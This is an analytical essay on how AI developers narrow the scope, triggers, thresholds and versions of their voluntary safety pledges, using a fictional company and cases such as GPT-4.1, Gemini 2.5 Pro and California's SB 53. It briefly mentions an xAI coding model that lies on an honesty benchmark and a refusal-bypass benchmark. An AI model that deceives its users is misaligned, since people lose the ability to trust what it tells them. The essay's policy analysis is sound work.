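# How Narrow Definitions Weaken Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

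## How a voluntary AI pledge is built

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will develop, test, release or restrain its AI systems. Since 2023 the largest developers have made many of them, some jointly with governments and some alone. Most concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each pledge defines them differently. A pledge's wording determines which cases it covers. A developer that reads the wording narrowly, or describes a new product in terms the wording doesn't cover, can comply with the wording while doing what the public thought it had promised not to do.

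### The main pledges

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives the full text of eight promises that several American developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models (the trained numbers that make up a model), and reward people who report flaws. They also promised signals that let users recognise AI-made audio and images, public reports on significant new models, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

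A second set of commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government published it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at the start, and four joined later. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company will stay below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to be publicly transparent about these plans, except where that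 would raise the risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They could change their approaches if they published the changes and the reasons.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks use if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, puts a model at the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development,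 whether or not it plans a release.

The frameworks differ a good deal in how much they promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34% and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. (The scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may do more than its document promises, or less.)

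### Four tests and one invented release

Whatever its subject, a promise of this kind creates a duty only when four things are true. The model has to be in scope. The trigger, the event that brings the duty into force, has to have happened, for instance a release. Any further condition has to hold, such as a test result above a threshold. And the text that contains the promise has to be still in force. In shorthand:

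*duty binds = model in scope AND trigger has occurred AND further condition met AND text in force*

Somebody has to read each of these parts and decide whether it is true, so what the pledge requires always depends on how they interpret it.

Because AND joins the four parts, the duty doesn't apply if any one of them is false. A critic who accuses a company of breaking its pledge must therefore win the argument on all four parts, while the company needs to win on only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each part has a 90% chance of surviving a determined effort to interpret it so that it doesn't apply, and that the four chances are independent. The chance that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a pledge in which every part looks solid would still fail about a third of the time.

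A carve-out is wording, or a reading of wording, that excludes some cases from a commitment by making one of the four parts false. Re-description means relabeling a system, a release or a risk so that it falls within a carve-out, without changing the conduct. For example, calling a release a "preview" helps a company avoid a commitment only if the text, or someone's reading of it, excludes previews.

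A fictional company, Larkfield, promises in version 2 of its safety policy: "Before we release a new frontier model that crosses our cyberattack threshold, we will put strict monitoring in place." In June it opens Larkfield 4, its most capable model yet, to two million subscribers. The company's own tests put the model above the threshold, but Larkfield has no strict monitoring. On a plain reading, it has released a new frontier model that crosses the threshold without strict monitoring, so it has broken its promise. The examples that follow relabel one of these four parts at a time.

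| Part | Plain description | New label | Larkfield's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | A new frontier model | "An upgrade to Larkfield 3" | The model is out of scope |
| Trigger | A release | "A research preview" | No release has happened yet |
| Further condition | A model above the cyberattack threshold | "The threshold concerns only models that can also work alone for days, which we can't yet measure" | The condition is unmet |
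| Text in force | Version 2 of the policy | "Version 2 was a working draft" | No promise was in force |

In every row the same two million people use the same model without the same monitoring. Only the description has moved.

The label "research preview" can also be accurate. It would have been if Larkfield had given the model to fifty testers for two weeks and then withdrawn it, and the public would have faced a much smaller risk. The label alone shows little, so an assessment has to check whether the company's conduct changed with the label and whether that change affects the danger the pledge addressed.

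The fourth part deserves more attention than it usually gets, because these texts change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them since February 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model came near the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a commitment first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

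### Breaches, weakenings and honest limits

Not every disappointing outcome is a carve-out, and lumping them together is unfair to some companies and too kind to others.

In an open breach, a company fails to perform a duty that applies to it. Some signatories did this when they missed the Seoul deadline. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no published framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, which had both signed in May 2024. IBM's case was less clear. It had summarised its existing governance practices, but METR did not count the summary as the framework for severe risks that signatories had promised.

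A company can weaken a pledge openly by publicly changing its text. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the earlier core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Many people thought this was a bad decision, but Anthropic did not claim that the old words had meant something else. Some changes are less open than others. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company revises its framework without a change log and a justification, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

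A limit on a pledge is honest if the companies making the pledge state it in advance. The companies that promised in 2023 to mark AI-made audio wrote in the same paragraph that the promise did not cover the default voices of AI assistants. Leaving those voices unmarked therefore does not break the promise.

A usable test for telling a carve-out from an honest limit is whether the pledge's makers and their audience would have expected it, when it was made, to cover the case. If they would have, a company's reading that now excludes the case is a carve-out of the kind that weakens pledges. Otherwise, the company is only keeping to what was agreed. Evidence of these expectations comes from the pledge's text, what the signatories told the press and governments when they signed, and how the company treated similar cases before the pledge became hard to keep. Larkfield fails the test on all four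 labels if it called every earlier model of this kind a new release and published version 2 without the word "draft".

The test also helps with cases that look like open breaches. In August 2025 the developer xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies, sorts failures into evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and puts this release under "ignoring". But xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. On the four-part scheme that is a claim about scope, which makes the case a disputed carve-out. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is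 arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent, which bears on whether anyone would have expected the exemption. The reply seems persuasive, since a rule about lying gives a reader little reason to think that coding models may lie more.

The expectation test gives no clear answer about cases nobody had in mind, which is one of at least three problems with it. A reader in July 2023 had little reason to ask whether a slower, more capable "thinking" mode of an existing model would count as a new model, and it would be dishonest to invent an expectation for that reader afterwards.

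A voluntary pledge also works less well when the companies making it and their audience expect different things from it. The 2023 White House document opens with a broad statement that developers must check that a product is safe before they release it. A page later, the scope clause limits the promises about particular models to those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. Someone who read only the first page would honestly disagree with someone who negotiated the second about what the companies had promised. A fair judge should probably give the published clause more weight than the preamble, but also recognize that the companies gained goodwill from the preamble.

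Some pledges are worded so loosely from the start that a company can hardly break them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most serious actions, including a pause in development. A company that promised to consider pausing has arguably kept its promise even if it considers the idea only briefly and then carries on.

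### Who decides what the words mean

Most commercially important promises are made to someone who can dispute how they are interpreted. A customer can take a contract to court, where the judge's reading replaces the seller's. A pledge to the public usually has no such party, so the company's own reading stands. The Seoul text leaves these judgments to the signatories. They develop and deploy further "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below thresholds they set themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their adherence.

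In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes a voluntary system in which laboratories design the standards, run the evaluations and interpret the results. Rost argues that more disclosure does not fix this because the system lacks an overseer outside the company. Rost rates the system as failing on four of six criteria from political theory, including accountability, but acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. Rost also credits the laboratories with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, makes a more cautious but compatible finding that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

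Governments accepted this arrangement partly because the alternatives looked worse. The developers held most of the technical knowledge, and in 2023 few officials could have written a sound threshold for dangerous biological capability. The technology also changes faster than legislatures work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A pledge takes effect at once, and the developer can revise it as the science improves. Even Gallagher, who thinks the arrangement is already breaking down, grants that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead. Federal policy in the United States still rests on that case. The accord of September 2026 keeps to self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers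 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### When a law adopts the company's text

California has since given legal force to frameworks that companies write for themselves, and its law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. When the developer deploys a new or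 substantially modified frontier model (broadly, makes it available to third parties), it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can include this summary in a system card, the document in which developers already report on a model's tests and risks.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. A vague framework is therefore easier to challenge in New York, at least on paper.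 The New York act also makes it a violation for a developer to fail to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue over it.

Set against the four tests, these laws firm up some parts of a pledge and leave others soft:

- **Scope.** The legislature now defines which models and developers the duties cover, so a company can't narrow the definition by itself.
- **Trigger.** The legislature also defines "deploy". But the framework has to explain how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to owe a new report, which hands part of the trigger back to the company.
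- **Further conditions.** Thresholds and safeguards remain the company's to write.
- **Text in force.** The company may change its framework whenever it likes. After a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Companies also no longer have the only say over what their commitments mean, since a state can now contest their reading. It is uncertain how much this matters, because both acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith, which may protect a narrow but sincere reading. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework under the California act. A company can also choose which document the law applies to. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept the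 Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond the legal minimum, as its foundation.

Officials in California have begun to doubt that companies should write their own AI safety standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents a November 2026 state report, which recommends that the state set baseline standards for every AI developer and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature would still have to turn those recommendations into law.

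## Which models a pledge covers

A pledge's scope clause states which models its promises cover. In 2023, the White House published a set of voluntary commitments twice, two months apart, with different scope clauses.

### Two scope clauses

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House's voluntary commitments, in July 2023. In that text, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Eight more companies, including Adobe, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed a different version in September. That version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead applies them to models that are more powerful overall than the "current most advanced model" that the company itself has produced.

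A plausible reason for the change is that a company like Adobe was unlikely ever to overtake GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the July wording would have committed it to almost nothing about its own models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House "modified the scope" when the second group joined. It's unclear whether the change also applied to the first seven companies.

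In both clauses, "overall" excludes a model that leads in one dangerous field but is mediocre elsewhere, and "more powerful" excludes a tie. Neither text defines power, so a reader has to choose between size, test scores and practical usefulness. Both clauses apply only to promises that mention particular models. They therefore limit the promises on red-teaming, guarding unreleased weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-made media and publishing reports, but not the promises to share information and to research societal risks. The promise to publish reports is narrower still, because it covers only "new significant model public releases within scope".

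The July text compares a new model with models that companies have *released*, while the September text compares it with models the company has *produced*. Suppose a company trains a very strong model, keeps it for internal use, and then sells a weaker one that still beats everything it sold before. The internal model doesn't affect whether the July text covers the new product, but it arguably puts the product outside the scope of the September text. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a company looking for an exemption could use it.

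### What "current" means

Neither clause specifies the date to which "current" refers. If it means the day of signing, the threshold stays fixed, and the pledge covers any model that surpasses what existed in 2023. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises with every advance.

The July text gives some support to each reading. It illustrates the frontier with "currently released models", naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2, which suggests a bar fixed at that date. But "e.g." introduces the list, so the named models are only examples, and a frontier by nature moves. If the bar stayed at GPT-4, the pledge would also soon cover many cheap, ordinary models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025, it reported that this small model matched or exceeded GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost.

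Commentators in 2023 mostly described the threshold for coverage by reference to the models then on the market. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) annotated the announcement for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Fist warned that the commitments would apply only to systems more capable than GPT-4. Godsoe (2023), in *US Voluntary AI Rules*, likewise equated the industry frontier with the named models. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the promises covered only "the next generation" of models.

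Others read the clause differently or passed over the problem. A commentary reposted by Malware News treated GPT-4 and the other named models as in scope, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "more powerful than". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quoted the definition without discussing whether the threshold moves. The summary in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) did not explain the scope clause and described reports on "AI models they release". The White House's public fact sheet, which Scharre and colleagues reprinted, also referred to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with no mention of a frontier.

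None of these commentators described a rising threshold. This supports the fixed reading less than it seems to, because they wrote soon after the signing, when both readings set the same threshold and nobody had to choose between them. Still, a company that relies on the moving reading has little evidence from 2023 that the public understood the promise that way.

### Four releases under both clauses

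An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a single score could measure overall power, and the industry's best model scored 100 when everyone signed. Two years later, the best released model scores 180. Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier, made both. The best score of its rival Moorgate has risen from 80 to 150, and that of Tarnway, which is struggling, from 40 to 60. The table lists four possible releases, each considered separately, and the score that the new model has to beat.

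| Release | July clause, fixed bar | July clause, moving bar | September clause, fixed bar | September clause, moving bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larkfield's record-setter (200) | Covered (100) | Covered (180) | Covered (100) | Covered (180) |
| Moorgate's strong second (170) | Covered (100) | Not covered (180) | Covered (80) | Covered (150) |
| Larkfield's cheaper model (130) | Covered (100) | Not covered (180) | Covered (100) | Not covered (180) |
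| Tarnway's new best (90) | Not covered (100) | Not covered (180) | Covered (40) | Covered (60) |

Only the record-setting model is covered in every case. With a moving threshold, the July clause covers one of the four releases, and Moorgate could stay outside it by always ranking second. The September clause covers Tarnway's model, the weakest of the four, but with a moving threshold it excludes Larkfield's cheaper model, which is much stronger.

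That cheaper model is the most awkward case. At 130, it beats every model that existed when the companies signed, but it is unremarkable by the time of its release. Under either clause, Larkfield must report on it if "current" means at signing, but not if it means at release.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI put itself in roughly this position on 14 April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 for software developers without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI said this on the grounds that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI named o3 and o4-mini as examples. It did not release those two models until 16 April, but it could have made nearly the same point with o1, which was already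 on sale.

The figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* give both sides something to use.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
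| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five at repairing software and well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science. A sincere reader could conclude that o1 was more powerful overall. With a moving bar, then, GPT-4.1 was probably out of scope. With a fixed bar it was plainly in scope, since it beat GPT-4o on all four tests and GPT-4o had itself succeeded GPT-4. "Not a frontier model" therefore answers the White House promise only if the bar moves. (OpenAI would also have had trouble arguing that the release was not "significant", because its own announcement called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI".)

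The critics' main complaint was that, without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had reached the level of risk at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o, though below that level, and then advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. GPT-4.1 could also take in a million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI promoted it as considerably better at running agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Both changes could affect what a malicious user can do with a model.

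OpenAI's fullest defence came a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. In a post that appears in Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*, he wrote that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models". Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT*, published on the day of the launch, independently supports part of this, judging that none of OpenAI's recent releases was "particularly frontier-shifting". The best version of the argument is that if a company has already tested and released a stronger model, a weaker one gives a would-be attacker little that is new, and staff time is better spent on the next model that might be dangerous.

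That seems right for dangerous knowledge and skills. It works less well for safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to misuse. In OpenAI's own tests from February 2025, o1 scored 0.87 out of 1 for safety on StrongReject, a benchmark that uses the most effective known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, while GPT-4o scored 0.37 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.34. All three did about equally well against tricks collected from human testers, but a reader who had only o1's StrongReject score would have badly overestimated the other two on that benchmark. OpenAI responded to the criticism in part. McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in the same month to publish its models' results on various safety benchmarks. A short card on how GPT-4.1 differed from GPT-4o would probably have met most of the objections at launch with little extra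 work.

### The same label, with a card

Less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1, OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same label but still published a card for it. OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM", meaning large language model. The company again justified the label by comparison, noting that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and the research agent deep research on most of the company's tests for severe risks. It still reported those tests at length in the card, rated the model's overall risk as medium, and included findings from two outside groups, Apollo Research and METR.

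Within hours, OpenAI deleted the line saying GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, calls the reasons unclear. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* disputed the line because this was the biggest model the general public had ever been able to test, and concluded that it "is a frontier model", if not an exciting one. They disagreed because OpenAI was judging "frontier" by capability and Interconnects by size, both of which are reasonable meanings of the word.

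There may be a sensible policy behind the different treatment. GPT-4.5 was a large step up in scale, and a developer can't be sure beforehand what extra scale will bring. If OpenAI had announced in advance that it would publish a card for every new scale and every new capability, leaving GPT-4.1 without one would have looked more like an honest limit than a carve-out. Instead, OpenAI published a card in February despite the label, then used the label in April to justify not publishing one. It then told developers that it would turn off GPT-4.5 in July because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities, which moved them from a model with a card to one without.

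Product names are no better as a guide to scope. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, until its results disappointed. Federal policy in 2026 faces a similar problem. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, from the partisan outlet NewsBusters, quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, on an executive order about sharing powerful models with the government. Sacks wrote that the order should cover only "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and leave out "incremental version numbers", such as the move from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. A step-change in capability is a reasonable criterion, but someone has to judge whether a model meets it, and companies choose their own version numbers.

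### Counting operations

Legislators have tried to avoid such arguments by setting compute thresholds, which bring a model into scope once the number of operations used to train it passes a set total. California's SB 53, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth of that. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

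A common estimate of the total is

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the European line and 10% short of the Californian one.

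Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 explicitly counts this stage, along with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and other material modifications. If the model attempts 10 million problems 64 times each, at 8,000 tokens per attempt, it generates about 5.1 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the stage adds 8 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5.1 × 10¹²), or roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This brings the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

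A developer could still claim that writing the attempts was *using* the model and that only the learning was training. That would reduce the extra stage to 0.9 × 10²⁵ and the total to 9.9 × 10²⁵. The claim is weak, since a model can't learn from attempts it never made and the act counts computing for reinforcement learning without any such exception. But a dispute about arithmetic and one defined term is far narrower than one about whether a model is "frontier".

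A more serious weakness is that training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Interconnects estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate, GPT-4.5 was above California's 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same week, would not count as a 10²⁶ model. The threshold would then have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Kahn reports that Claude appeared to do better on benchmark scores posted by users.

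Distillation widens this gap. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a much smaller "student" on its answers, which gives the student much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The law also counts computation used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but it's doubtful whether a student with entirely new parameters counts as a modified version of its teacher. The company that built the teacher would still have to produce a safety framework, but it could argue that it didn't have to report separately on the student.

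Training compute totals leave out the compute used to run a model. A company can get better answers from the same parameters by letting a model reason for longer, or by running many attempts in parallel and combining them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run using the second method. OpenAI generally relies on the ordinary version's safety results for both, but it tests Pro separately in certain cases because the setting could materially change the risks. Both versions have the same training total, so any threshold based on training would treat them identically.

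### The case for bright lines

SB 53 pairs its compute threshold with the $500 million revenue test, which includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't escape the act by moving a model into a small subsidiary. But the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory that earns $100 million one year and $2 billion the next stays below the threshold throughout the second year. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up with few customers could build a model as capable as any.

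Such thresholds can still be defended. Training near 10²⁶ operations costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so a university group or small company is very unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, and the revenue test protects most of those that do. Fist defended the narrow scope of the 2023 commitments on similar grounds, arguing that the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems, while so many could build specialised ones that getting pledges from them all would be "near impossible". A published number also lets a developer work out before training starts whether the law will apply. Small developers seem to value that certainty. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics fear an unpublished federal rulebook may quietly decide who gets a head start.

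A number is also easier to check than a word like "frontier", at least for a court or regulator that can demand training records. Outsiders have a harder time because they may have to estimate a model's size. OpenAI never disclosed the size of GPT-4.5, which the experts Kahn cites put at 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Interconnects guessed 5 to 7 trillion, with only about 600 billion active for any one token. The formula for training compute uses active parameters, so an outsider who used the total instead would overestimate the compute about tenfold.

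For these reasons, compute and revenue work better as a first filter than as a measure of risk, and someone has to keep the filter up to date. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advised California to ensure that a capable body regularly updates which models a policy covers. Without updates, a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss more and more dangerous models as the technology improves, whereas a fixed reading of "current" as GPT-4's ability covers more and more harmless ones.

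## What counts as deployment: previews, experimental releases and internal use

Many promises about a model apply only once its developer deploys or releases it. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to assess risks "before deploying" a model. The text in AGORA defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so a company can accept that a model is in scope and still argue that it hasn't deployed the model yet, even while the public is using it.

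### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as beating rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it free from the first day, according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper from a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Google published nothing about safety tests. By 3 April, TIME reports, Google had made the model available to every free user, hundreds of millions of people in all, and had written on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

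Google gave two explanations for the missing report. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Google would then publish a model card on the tests it had already run. Neither explanation mentioned outside testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, but Google didn't answer in its statement.

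Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It covered Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model under a new label. The card was short (Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight) and didn't mention outside testing. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them, and neither did a longer technical report in June.

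On 29 August, a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians wrote to the chief executive of Google DeepMind about the case in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). TIME reported 60 signatories at publication, and the letter now lists 63. The parliamentarians wrote that a system open to anyone on the internet "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state which outsiders test each model and when. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It added that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested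 the model, and confirmed that the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March.

### The letter and the spirit of the Seoul text

Whether Google broke its commitments depends on which clause a critic means and whether the critic judges Google by the wording or the purpose.

| Seoul clause | What Google did | Letter | Spirit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph I: assess risks before deployment, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Reported internal tests before release, and gave the UK institute the model afterwards | Probably kept | Partly kept |
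| Opening clause: "publicly report" capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Published a short card after 22 days and fuller results after 34 | Kept, since the clause sets no date | Not kept at launch |
| Paragraph VII: be publicly transparent about how the company carries out the commitments | Published its test results late, and withheld the testers' names until August | Arguable | Weakly kept |
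| Paragraph VIII: explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks | Mentioned unnamed testers after 34 days, and named some after five months | Probably broken until August | Broken until August |

The wording of paragraph I helps Google because it requires only the company's own assessment before deployment and gives outside evaluations a role "as appropriate". The UK institute also isn't part of Google's home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. But an outside test that starts after a release can't inform the decision to release, and informing that decision is the main reason to test beforehand. TIME doesn't say when the other three testers got access, so some outside testing may have come earlier.

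Google's position is also fairly strong on reporting, because the Seoul text doesn't say when a report is due. Google therefore didn't need to call the model "experimental" to comply with the clause as written. Doshi's explanation makes sense only if people expected a report at launch, so it is decent evidence that they did. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, said the delay could mean either that Google hadn't finished its tests when it released the model or that it had a new policy of withholding results until the model reached all users. Google's own statements rule out the first explanation. The second is roughly what Doshi had described, and it leaves the public without the results during the months when the model is newest.

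Paragraph VIII is the one PauseAI says Google breached explicitly, rather than in spirit, and PauseAI has the stronger argument. Google could reply that the paragraph requires only a general account of how outsiders take part, not names or a separate account for each release. But reporters asked in April whether governments had tested this model, and a promise to explain means little if the company can decline to answer. Paragraph VII allows secrecy where disclosure would raise risks or expose commercial information, but Google named the testers in August without apparent harm, so it is hard to see what the secrecy had protected.

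The parliamentarians overstate the delay when they write that the card appeared a month after the release, but they are right about the label. The 2023 White House promise on reports applied to "public releases", and Nolan and Kahn judge that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in its scope. A free release to hundreds of millions of people is public, whether or not it is also an experiment. In Google's favour, it had used the label before. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of its cards, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". That example also shows a weakness in Doshi's rule, because if a card is due only at the production launch, a model that never reaches production never needs a card.

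### California's definition of "deploy"

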